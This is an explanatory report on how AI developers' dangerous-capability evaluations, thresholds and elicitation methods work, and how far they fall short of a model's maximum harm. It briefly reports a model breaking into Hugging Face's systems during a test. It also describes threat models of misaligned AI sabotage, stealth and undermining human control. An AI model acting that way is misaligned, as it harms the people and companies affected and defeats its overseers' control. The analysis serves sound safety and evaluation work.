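# Do AI developers' capability tests measure the maximum harm a model could enable?

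## What does a dangerous capability test measure, and what would the maximum be?

A dangerous capability test checks whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. These tests usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research that a model carries out by itself. Developers run them during training and before release, and use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. Many have published documents describing their procedures, often called frontier safety frameworks. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated such a document in 2025, and several added safeguards to new models that year because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

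If testers find little dangerous capability, a developer may release the model with fewer protections. It therefore matters whether the testers looked for the maximum harm the model could enable or only measured how it performed in the cases they picked.

### Where the tests came from

The current form of the idea dates from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which proposed that developers test for harms on an extreme scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Very few tests at the time looked for harm that large. The paper separated what a model can do from its propensity, meaning its tendency to use a capability harmfully. It listed nine capabilities to look for, including hacking, deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation (a model's ability to copy itself and keep running elsewhere).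 A team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had already tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release.

By the end of 2023, Google had included a section on dangerous capabilities in *Gemini*, the report on its first Gemini models. The stronger models solved entry-level hacking puzzles but struggled with those that needed longer exploration and planning. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines a dangerous capability test as one that uses a system's performance at stand-in tasks to assess whether it is approaching or has passed a level of ability that unlocks severe harm. It cites *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) for this definition.

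### From a worry to a score

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) summarizes dangerous capability testing in four steps. Testers work out how the model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for that harm, try to get the model to do them, and act if it can.

Suppose a small town buries a wooden token each summer and publishes twelve clues to its hiding place. The hunt runs for fourteen days, and whoever finds the token wins a prize. A company is about to release a new chatbot, and the organisers worry that somebody will use it to find the token on the first day and spoil the hunt for everyone else.

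They start with the decision that the test should inform, as *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends. They must decide whether to keep this year's clues or write harder ones. Next they write a threat model, which describes who could cause harm, with what resources, by what steps and with what result. In their threat model, a visitor who has never hunted before works alone with a phone and the chatbot. The visitor solves the clues, combines the answers to find the spot on the map, and digs up the token on day one.

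Gekker and colleagues advise testers to concentrate on the abilities along that path that would make a critical difference, for instance because attackers currently get stuck without them. Any visitor can read a map and use a spade, but most can't solve the ciphers the clues are written in, so the organisers test cipher-solving. Real threat models narrow a test in the same way. In Gekker and colleagues' example, the feared attackers are software developers who work inside critical infrastructure. They already know the target, so the test can skip researching it from outside and look at whether the model helps them move from one machine to another.

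The organisers do not want to type this year's clues into a chatbot, so they write twenty new ones in the same style. These are proxy tasks, which are safer or cheaper tasks that stand in for the harmful one. Testers rely heavily on proxies because they don't want a model to build a weapon just to find out whether it can. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which deals with cyberattacks, counts proxy tasks as adequate if a model's failure to reach the set score implies that the risk is of no concern. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this demanding condition holds only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the harmful act. A visitor who can't solve the new clues might still find the token by following the organisers' footprints.

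The next step is elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. When simply asked each clue, the chatbot solves six out of twenty. The organisers then add a scaffold (software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and work through many steps) and allow ten attempts at each clue, and the chatbot solves thirteen at least once. AI developers may also test a reduced-refusal version of a model, which seldom declines harmful requests, so that refusals do not hide its ability.

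Six and thirteen are both correct scores for the same chatbot. As *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) puts it, "capability is elicited, not intrinsic". Which score matters depends on the threat. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes average from best-case performance, and argues that benchmarks (large standard sets of automatically graded tasks) suit the average better. A visitor can check each answer against the map and discard nine wrong ones, so the organisers should care about the best of ten attempts. If every wrong answer led to a day of wasted digging, the average would be the better guide.

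Finally, the organisers compare the score with a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance that calls for stronger safeguards. They chose fifteen because the town's veteran hunters solve about that many. The score of thirteen is below the threshold, so the clues stay. Gekker and colleagues want experts to be able to agree on whether a model has crossed its threshold, and to argue about where to set it before the results come in.

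### Capability, uplift and risk

A score of thirteen out of twenty measures what the chatbot can do, which is different from what a given visitor could achieve with it. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the resources they had before.

To measure it, the organisers recruit forty visitors. Half get the chatbot, and half get only a search engine and the town library. The first group solves nine clues on average and the second solves three. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express uplift as a ratio:

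$$U = \frac{\text{performance with the model}}{\text{performance without it}}$$

Here U is 9/3, or 3. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend running the model alone on the same tasks, to see whether the person contributes anything. In this case the chatbot alone did better than the visitors who used it, perhaps because they asked poor questions or gave up early. A model's ability on its own can therefore overstate the uplift it gives people, as well as understate it.

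The same chatbot also has a different uplift for each kind of person. Suppose the veterans are already close to finding the token and go from fifteen clues to sixteen. That extra clue may be all they lacked, but their ratio is only about 1.07, so the novices look like the bigger worry. The ratio also leaves out the starting chance of success, so a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 gives the same U as a rise from 15% to 75%. If people cannot do the task at all without help, the denominator is zero and U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for the highest level of scrutiny.

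Good data on uplift are scarce. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and criticised their small samples, missing control groups and methods too different to compare. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also finds that few tests have representative numbers of human participants, and that companies often study direct uplift too little, including in hacking.

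The risk that remains after safeguards are added is different again. If the chatbot's maker added a filter that blocks questions about the hunt, the chatbot could still solve thirteen clues, but visitors would get fewer answers from it. The remaining risk would depend on how many people try, how often they get around the filter, and what else the town does to protect its token.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) shows that a model's behaviour with safeguards may not reflect its ability. The study tested two OpenAI models of the time, o1 and GPT-4o, on chemistry questions drawn from a benchmark of weapons-related knowledge. Both showed similar ability, with 70–75% accuracy, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%. Someone who saw only the compliance figures could easily have thought o1 knew less. *FUSE* (2026),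 a framework for tests of this kind, warns that developers can cause the same confusion by tuning a filter, which can improve a safety score without changing the underlying ability.

Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it acts against its developer's intentions. Under this rule, developers assess the worst case before accounting for safeguards, and can then judge how strong the safeguards need to be.

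### Maximum harm as a formula

Take the maximum harm to be the largest harm over all scenarios, all actors and all elicitation methods. Let S be the set of scenarios, A the set of actors and E the set of elicitation methods. Write H(s, a, e) for the harm that actor a could cause in scenario s by using the model with method e, over and above what a could cause without it. If a method is out of an actor's reach, H is zero for that pair. Then:

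$$H_{\max} = \max_{s \in S,\; a \in A,\; e \in E} H(s, a, e)$$

A test covers only some scenarios, some actors and some methods. Call these subsets S′, A′ and E′:

$$H_{\text{test}} = \max_{s \in S',\; a \in A',\; e \in E'} H(s, a, e) \;\le\; H_{\max}$$

For the treasure hunt, the harm could be the number of days of the hunt that the chatbot costs the town. Suppose the true values for the clue-solving scenario are these:

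| Actor | Plain questions | Scaffold and ten attempts | Further training on old hunts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone visitor | 0 days | 4 days | 6 days |
| Club of veterans | 1 day | 7 days | 13 days |

The organisers tested only the lone visitor, with plain questions and with the scaffold, so the largest harm they could have found is four days, while the largest in the table is thirteen. In a scenario they never considered, somebody uses the chatbot to design a convincing fake token and claims the prize on the first morning, and the town loses all fourteen days.

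The tested maximum cannot exceed the true one, because the full set includes every tested combination. Adding scenarios, actors or methods can raise the tested maximum but cannot lower it. This does not show how far apart the two maximums are, and they are equal if the testers happened to include the worst combination. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also uses sets to represent what testers have left out, and cautions that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists.

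All three sets are hard to cover. The UK government's AI Security Institute notes that malicious actors differ widely in their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power, so "the attacker" covers many kinds of people. Even a deliberate search for the worst case is limited in scope. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss, which anyone can download, to be as capable as possible at biology and cybersecurity. This was a strong attempt at elicitation, but it covered only those two domains.

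The inequality also assumes that testers can observe H, but they can only estimate it from scores on proxy tasks. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured rate of harmful output depends on the elicitation procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling as well as on the model.

If the proxies are faithful, so that the estimate matches the real harm for each combination tested, the tested maximum cannot exceed the true one, but it can if the proxies are too easy. Suppose the organisers' twenty new clues closely resembled old ones whose answers were online. The chatbot could have recalled the answers without deciphering anything, and would do much worse on this year's clues. Kapoor and colleagues describe the same problem in benchmarks, where test questions leak into training data and any task precise enough to grade automatically is also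 precise enough to train on. They note that tests can also underestimate a model, such as when a capable model fails because it meets a CAPTCHA or a limit on how often it may use a service.

A test can overstate the harm in the scenario it covers and still miss a more harmful scenario. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

### Relative, bottleneck and threat simulation assessments

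Developers use different tests for different models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a 2025 report from an industry body of AI developers, describes three common types of assessment.

A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one already assessed. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model judged safe to release without safeguards, the developer can infer that the new model is acceptable too. If it scores about the same as a model that needed safeguards, the developer can release it with similar ones. The work is mostly automated and takes days. But the comparison doesn't itself estimate harm, and any mistake in the earlier judgement carries over to the new model. The Forum warns that a model can score lower on standard benchmarks and still have a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, that needs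 separate study.

A bottleneck assessment tests a model for a specific ability that experts believe attackers lack and would need to cause severe harm. The cipher test was one example. These assessments take a few days to a couple of weeks when a model is near a threshold. In biology, testers might ask whether a model can troubleshoot virology lab work as well as a trained expert. If the model falls well short, they can argue that an attacker using it still couldn't cause severe harm, however good the model is at other steps. That argument fails if the experts chose the wrong bottleneck, and it can also fail if an attacker combines two models that each supply what the other lacks.

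A threat simulation assessment runs through a substantial part of the scenario from end to end. Testers might have novices carry out a safe version of a core sequence of laboratory steps, some with the model and some without, and compare how often they succeed. In the town, volunteers would hunt for a dummy token in a neighbouring park. Such a test measures uplift directly, without assuming which step is the bottleneck, but it is still a proxy. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a rigorous study removes obstacles a real attacker would face by supplying a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, which can make the model look more dangerous than it is. If the model appears to help little, the reason may be that the study had too few participants or used a scenario slightly different from the one that matters. There is also no agreed method for turning the result into an estimate of real-world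 risk.

In the simplest sequence, a developer starts with the relative assessment and moves to a more demanding type if the result is inconclusive. Each move brings the estimate of H in the formula closer to reality but takes more resources, so the developer can cover fewer scenarios, actors and methods. The Forum considers simulations so expensive that developers may do best to run them periodically and apply the findings to representative models. The most realistic evidence about a new model may then come from a study of an older one.

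## How do developers decide which harms to test?

An AI developer's safety framework largely determines which scenarios and actors its tests cover (S′ and A′ in the formula above). The framework describes the harms the developer is worried about and sets capability thresholds for them. Testers then design tests to find out whether a model is near a threshold. If the framework leaves out a harm, there may be no test for it.

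OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for AI research. Only OpenAI and Google set one for cyberattacks, and only Google sets one for manipulation.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives explicit rules for choosing harms. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It set the bar this high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it handles many smaller harms through other policies. OpenAI makes a capability a "tracked category", which it tests before every major release, if the risk meets five criteria:

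- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** At least one plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm.
- **Net new:** Nobody could cause the outcome with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI, at the same scale, with the same kind of attacker or for the same cost.
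- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** People feel the harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because there is no feasible way to remedy it.

Under the "net new" criterion, a novice making a biological weapon would count as new because novices could not make one in 2021, even though state laboratories could. Comparing every model with that fixed date also makes gradual increases in risk easier to see. If OpenAI compared each model only with the previous one, many small improvements could together help attackers a lot without any single model looking much more dangerous than the last.

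OpenAI's list has three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Biology fits the criteria most easily. A model could enable harm by giving people expertise they lack, and OpenAI can test whether it does. Its tests cover five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release, and include questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI thinks a novel agent could kill millions of people, with few defences available. Chemical weapons are in the same category, but OpenAI gives priority to biological tests because biological threats could be more severe.

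AI would mostly change the scale and cost of cyberattacks, since skilled hackers could already break into well-defended systems in 2021. OpenAI worries that automation would greatly increase the number of familiar attacks and upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

These harms are less obviously irremediable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, argues that biological, chemical and cyber misuse is relatively low-stakes when a company runs the model on its own servers, because small-scale misuse would probably happen first and the company could then withdraw the model. But withdrawing the model wouldn't help if the first serious attack were very large, or if somebody had stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and could run it without the company.

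OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement, even though it does not injure anyone directly, because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would be new, hard to follow and perhaps impossible to reverse. New dangers could then appear faster than the company's oversight could deal with them.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and moved nuclear risk

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in the same April 2025 revision. It said that persuasion risks do not fit the criteria, without specifying which criteria they fail, and that many of these risks need society-wide solutions. It did not argue that models are bad at persuading people. It said it would handle the risks through rules for how its models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

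The most likely obstacle is the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion, since public opinion usually changes slowly and other people can argue back. The definition of severe harm may be another, because it is based on deaths, grave injuries and financial losses, and someone could manipulate an election without causing much of any of these.

OpenAI lists manipulation as a harm again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document it wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union. The framework covers influence operations and election interference, but OpenAI calls its approach to them exploratory. It sets levels of ability for cyberattacks but not for these harms, so there is no threshold that a test could show a model had crossed. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before release.

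The legal document also sets a much lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An attack that killed 500 people would meet that threshold but would not count as severe harm under the *Preparedness Framework*. Yet the upper levels of ability in biology and cybersecurity, which trigger OpenAI's main safeguards, are nearly the same in both documents.

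OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a "research category", meaning it studies the risk and works on tests but does not formally track it. It noted that an attacker would need fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about building weapons, and tests whether they do. A nuclear weapon could easily cause severe harm by OpenAI's definition, so the reasons for the move were the obstacles to building one and the difficulty of measuring the risk.

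OpenAI also made a research category of a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. It decided that its threat models for this ability were not yet mature enough for a tracked category.

### How Anthropic and Google choose

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risks, by which the company means the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. The policy has no checklist like OpenAI's, but Anthropic promises to use its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months, to explain how it chooses threat models. The policy sets four thresholds, for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

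There is no threshold for cyberattacks. However good a model is at hacking, that ability alone cannot cross a threshold in Anthropic's policy.

In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google first identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm. It then sets thresholds, called critical capability levels, each defined as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model would need to cause such harm. In April 2026 Google added tracked capability levels for risks that could be significant at a lower level of ability. One covers chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that could do significant but not severe harm, so the addition extended Google's tests towards smaller harms rather than larger ones.

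Google kept both areas that OpenAI moved. Its weapons threshold includes nuclear and radiological attacks, and it has an exploratory threshold for manipulation. Because two large developers made opposite decisions about similar risks, a harm's absence from one developer's list is weak evidence that the harm is unimportant.

The companies also set different thresholds for the same harm, such as accelerating AI research. OpenAI's Critical threshold is progress about five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months, or an AI agent that is better than human research scientists. Anthropic's is a doubling in the rate of progress that plausibly comes largely from automation, or models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Google has one threshold for a substantial acceleration from historical rates and a higher one for models that can do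 the work of any team at Google that improves AI. These thresholds are not directly comparable, but one company could easily report that a model had crossed its threshold while another reported that a similar model had not.

All three frameworks have changed often. On December 2, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as current. Google's latest appears to be version 3.1, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in an addition to an older post. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, uses both the critical and tracked levels.

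OpenAI's version 2 is the oldest of the three and is due for replacement. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would change the framework, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that a rewrite was under way. There was no sign of a published version 3 by early December.

The table gives the attacker or other actor that each threshold assumes, along with the harm and its severity.

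| Threshold | Assumed actor | Type of harm | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: biology and chemistry, High | Novice with a basic technical background | Attack with a known agent | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| OpenAI: biology and chemistry, Critical | Expert, or the model working alone with laboratory equipment | Attack with a novel agent, or fully automated production of a known or novel one | Possibly millions of deaths |
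| OpenAI: cybersecurity, High | Not named | Many more attacks, including on reasonably well-defended systems | Same as the first row |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity, Critical | Lone attacker, or the model working alone | New kinds of attack on well-defended critical systems | Catastrophe, with no figure |
| OpenAI: self-improvement, High | OpenAI's own researchers | AI research starts to accelerate | Early warning of later harm |
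| OpenAI: self-improvement, Critical | The model itself | AI improves too fast for people to oversee | Possible loss of human control |
| Anthropic: known weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Chemical or biological attack | Catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic: novel weapons | Well-funded team with recent PhDs | Chemical or biological attack with a new agent | As bad as COVID-19 or worse |
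| Anthropic: misaligned AI | The model itself | Sabotage where people rely heavily on AI | Much higher odds of a later global catastrophe |
| Anthropic: automated research | AI that does the work of top research teams | Very fast progress in AI, weapons or other fields | Threat to international security or the balance of power |
| Google: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Attacker with low to medium resources | Attack with such a weapon | Severe at the critical level, significant at the tracked level |
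| Google: cyber | Not named | High-impact cyberattack | Severe |
| Google: manipulation | Not named | Large changes in beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | Severe |
| Google: stealth and situational awareness | The model itself | Undermining human control | Significant |
| Google: AI research | Google's own teams and models, or somebody who steals a model | AI progress that society cannot manage | Severe |

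### How the assumed attacker changes the test

OpenAI's two thresholds for biology and chemistry need different tests. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat meaningfully more than the tools of 2021 did. It reaches the Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents in US health authorities' most dangerous class. It also reaches the Critical threshold if it can complete the whole process without people once it is connected to the right equipment.

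To test for the High threshold, testers can measure the model's uplift for novices. The threats are known, so experts can write questions that have correct answers. Testing for the Critical threshold requires expert participants, who are scarce and expensive, because testers would learn very little from novices. Testers also have no answer key for an agent that does not exist yet. The automated version requires a third kind of test, in which the model uses tools without human help.

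A test result for one type of attacker doesn't carry over to another. A model that explains standard laboratory methods clearly could help a novice a great deal but an expert hardly at all. A model that is good at designing proteins could save an expert months, while a novice wouldn't know what to do with the designs.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, which Carter Musheno wrote as an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes these differences using ladders and gates. A gate is the point where a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. A ladder is what the actor can use to reach it, such as money, expertise, materials, staff and access. Each actor already has some rungs, and an AI model adds more. A gate's height represents how hard it is to reach, not how severe the harm would be.

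In the treasure hunt, the veterans may have been missing only one step, while the novices gained several and could still have been far from the token. A test that counts the steps a model adds therefore also needs to record how many the attacker could already complete.

For example, CSIS notes that a model can explain uranium enrichment but cannot supply centrifuges or fissile material, so an ordinary person would still be far from able to build a nuclear weapon. Musheno also cites David Allison and Stephen Herzog, who argued in 2025 that AI could lower the knowledge barriers for states that already have scientists, industry or civilian nuclear facilities. The same model could therefore appear almost harmless in a test that assumes a novice user but quite dangerous in one that assumes such a state.

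No weapons threshold in the table names a state as the attacker. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons. Its current policy instead describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, which Anthropic considers realistic for actual attackers. That description could fit a small state programme but is of little use for assessing a large one.

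Developers have good reasons to concentrate on weaker attackers. Weaker attackers are much more numerous, and Google expects those with low to medium resources to gain the most from a model's help with weapons. But the largest gain in ability may not produce the largest harm. A state programme might gain only a little and still do far more damage with it.

OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity says that targets must be "reasonably hardened" but doesn't describe the attacker. The corresponding level in OpenAI's legal document is a little more specific, as it refers to small organisations. Both versions emphasise automation, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that AI could massively boost human hackers before it automates their work. The wording may cover this, since it presents automation as one way to remove the bottlenecks attackers face. But testers who take it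 literally would run the model by itself, and could miss how much it helps a skilled team.

For AI research, the most important user is the developer. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Google says that attackers may put much more effort into getting dangerous abilities out of a model than its testers do, so most areas call for caution. But it does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than Google does, so it may also use its own rate of progress as evidence. Developers have no such evidence for biological weapons, because none of them is trying to build them.

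### Do developers test what is easy to measure?

It is reasonable to suspect that developers choose harms they already know how to test. OpenAI's rules partly support this suspicion, because a risk that is plausible, severe, new and irremediable still fails the "measurable" criterion if nobody can build a good test for it. It then becomes a research category at most.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers any field where fast progress could threaten international security or the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons development or AI. For now, the company evaluates only AI research under this threshold, partly because that field is "more tractable to assess" than the others. A model could therefore become very good at weapons research without these evaluations detecting it, although the evaluations for the separate chemical and biological weapons thresholds might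 detect some of it.

Anthropic also gives two reasons besides convenience for testing AI research. AI research probably suits the current strengths of AI systems, so dangerous ability is likely to appear there early. AI systems that can do this research could also speed up AI progress so much that the other threats follow quickly. If so, a test of AI research gives some warning of danger in the other fields, but only if that danger comes from faster AI progress.

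It is hard to tell whether developers test a harm because it is dangerous or because it is easy to test, since many harms are both. CSIS points out that AI training favours skills that are relatively easy to check, such as coding. Developers can check automatically whether a program works, so they can train models on millions of programming problems, and models improve quickly. The same automatic checks make hacking easier to test. A developer that tested only what was easy would therefore still find some of the abilities that are growing fastest.

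Some of the choices don't fit the suspicion that developers pick harms because they are easy to test. Hacking is among the easier abilities to test, yet Anthropic has no threshold for it. It has one for the risk from misaligned AI systems, which is much harder to assess because it depends on how much people rely on a system, what the system can access and how well it can deceive them. Google kept manipulation on its list of harms while admitting that research on it is at an early stage. OpenAI put biological tests ahead of chemical ones because it considered biological harms more severe.

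AI research has also been hard to assess. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold as it was then defined, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Anthropic revised its definition of the threshold in April and again in July 2026, and says it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

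Developers leave some very severe harms without a full test because they can't measure them well, though they don't just choose the harms that are easiest to test. In the formula, this removes scenarios from S′ for reasons unrelated to how much harm they could cause. If the worst scenario is hard to measure, the tested maximum will be too low, and better testing of the remaining scenarios won't correct it.

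OpenAI could defend the "measurable" criterion by arguing that a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it, and that a poor test might falsely reassure people. But a developer could instead treat a model as dangerous until somebody shows that it isn't. OpenAI has done this within the areas it tracks, by treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. Its commitments are weaker for research categories, where it promises to study the risks and lists possible responses, such as stronger safeguards for nuclear risk in consultation with the US government.

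### Thresholds as triggers for safeguards

Developers can also reply that their thresholds were never meant to find the maximum harm. Companies use a threshold to decide when to add safeguards, so they only need to know whether a model has become dangerous enough to require them. OpenAI describes its thresholds in roughly this way. Google goes further by deliberately looking for the minimal capabilities needed for severe harm.

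The organisers of the treasure hunt chose fifteen solved clues as their threshold for writing harder ones. They would write harder clues whether the chatbot solved sixteen or twenty, so they don't need to spend another month finding out exactly how many it can solve.

OpenAI, for example, took precautions with its Astra model without having to establish the most damage it could do. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and its strictest security for work involving the model. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, partly because of Astra and partly because another model had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face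 during a test. OpenAI took these steps more than three weeks before it concluded, in *Path to Astra* on September 1, that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

This is a good defence of thresholds, but it depends on the safeguards being strong enough for any model above the threshold. OpenAI has a higher threshold, Critical, for models that pass its High threshold and then become much more capable, but it has none above Critical. Two models could both be rated Critical even if one could do ten times as much damage as the other, and OpenAI could not tell from the rating that the more dangerous one needed stronger safeguards.

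In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached a Critical level, and that it would halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said the Critical threshold for cybersecurity sounded "extremely high". Astra reached that threshold less than a year and a half later, apparently before the updated framework was ready, and OpenAI had to work out the safeguards while it was still assessing the model.

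The defence also works only for harms that have a threshold. Safeguards are often specific to one kind of misuse, so a filter that blocks questions about pathogens would not stop an influence campaign. Even within one area, somebody has to think of the uses to block. Anthropic plans to deal with novel weapons partly by extending its existing protections to more uses, covering the most likely routes to that kind of attack. If an attacker finds a route outside that set, the protections triggered by crossing the threshold will not cover it.

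## How hard do developers push a model during a test?

After a developer chooses a harm and sets a threshold, its testers decide how much effort to put into elicitation. In the formula, this decision determines E′, the set of methods a test covers.

OpenAI wants its tests to approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, testers use the most capable settings, a version of the model that refuses fewer requests, and the best available scaffolds. They also adapt the test to the access attackers will have, for example by training the model further if OpenAI plans to release its weights.

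This aim covers only the methods one assumed attacker would use, so a test built on it may not find the model's limit. In the treasure hunt, organisers who tested only what the lone visitor could do would have missed the greater harm the club of veterans could cause. OpenAI's approach finds the worst case only if the threat model describes the most dangerous attacker.

Attackers' methods also improve after a model's release. OpenAI therefore regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in real use, and says it reassesses its tests as techniques change. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) also says that more prompting, further training, longer runs or different scaffolds could bring out behaviour that OpenAI's tests did not.

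### Removing refusals

A grader usually marks a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model can score low on a biology test even if it could answer most of the questions correctly.

OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge that people seldom write down. The model scored 63%, below the threshold of 80%, which is what experts score when their most common answer to each question is taken as the group's answer. When OpenAI counted every refusal and every deliberately incomplete answer as correct, the score rose to 90%. These scores imply 38 correct answers, 16 refused or deliberately incomplete ones, and 6 wrong ones. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, leaves refused questions out of its scores, and its method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold.

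The correction mattered less on tests where Astra refused less often. Its score rose from 56% to 63% on virology troubleshooting and from 41% to 45% on finding errors in published laboratory procedures.

Counting refusals as successes is cautious, but testers are still guessing what the model would have answered. A reduced-refusal version gives real answers, though it reveals hidden ability only if the ordinary version was refusing. Making one takes an extra round of training, and testers have to check that this training hasn't damaged the model's other abilities. OpenAI ran both versions of Astra on its harder biological tests, which concern help for experts, and found little difference. The reduced-refusal version scored 0.35 at predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, and the ordinary version scored 0.40. They scored 0.45 and 0.42, respectively, at predicting how well certain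 viruses enter cells.

### Tools and scaffolds

A model that can run code, search the web and keep notes can do things it can't do by answering a question once. In 2024, Meta published low scores on a set of hacking tests and concluded that language models at the time were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence. Other researchers then let models reason step by step and use basic tools on the same tests, and the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%.

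Few recent comparisons isolate the effect of a scaffold so clearly. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, gives rough estimates based on published coding results. Scores with a simpler scaffold were about 53% of the original, and scores without tools were about 69%. But the models in these comparisons also differed, so some of the drop came from using an older or weaker model.

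Gringras and Salahshoor also show how small shortfalls compound. If a tester gets nine settings slightly wrong and each error preserves 90% of the model's performance, only 0.9⁹, or about 39%, remains. The real loss could be smaller, because a good choice in one setting can make up for a bad one in another.

Building a better scaffold mainly takes engineers' time. Testers can't know in advance which design will suit a new model, and they may have only a few weeks before release. Attackers can keep improving their scaffolds for as long as people use the model.

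### Longer computing time

Testers usually cap how many tokens, or fragments of words, a model may read and write on each task. A model that reaches the cap fails the task, even if it was about to succeed.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much ability these caps hide. The team, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks. They summarised each model's earlier work so that it could continue past its normal memory limit, and allowed up to 999 answers per run. The table shows the average gain over the usual budget, or over the top of the usual range where published budgets vary.

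| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

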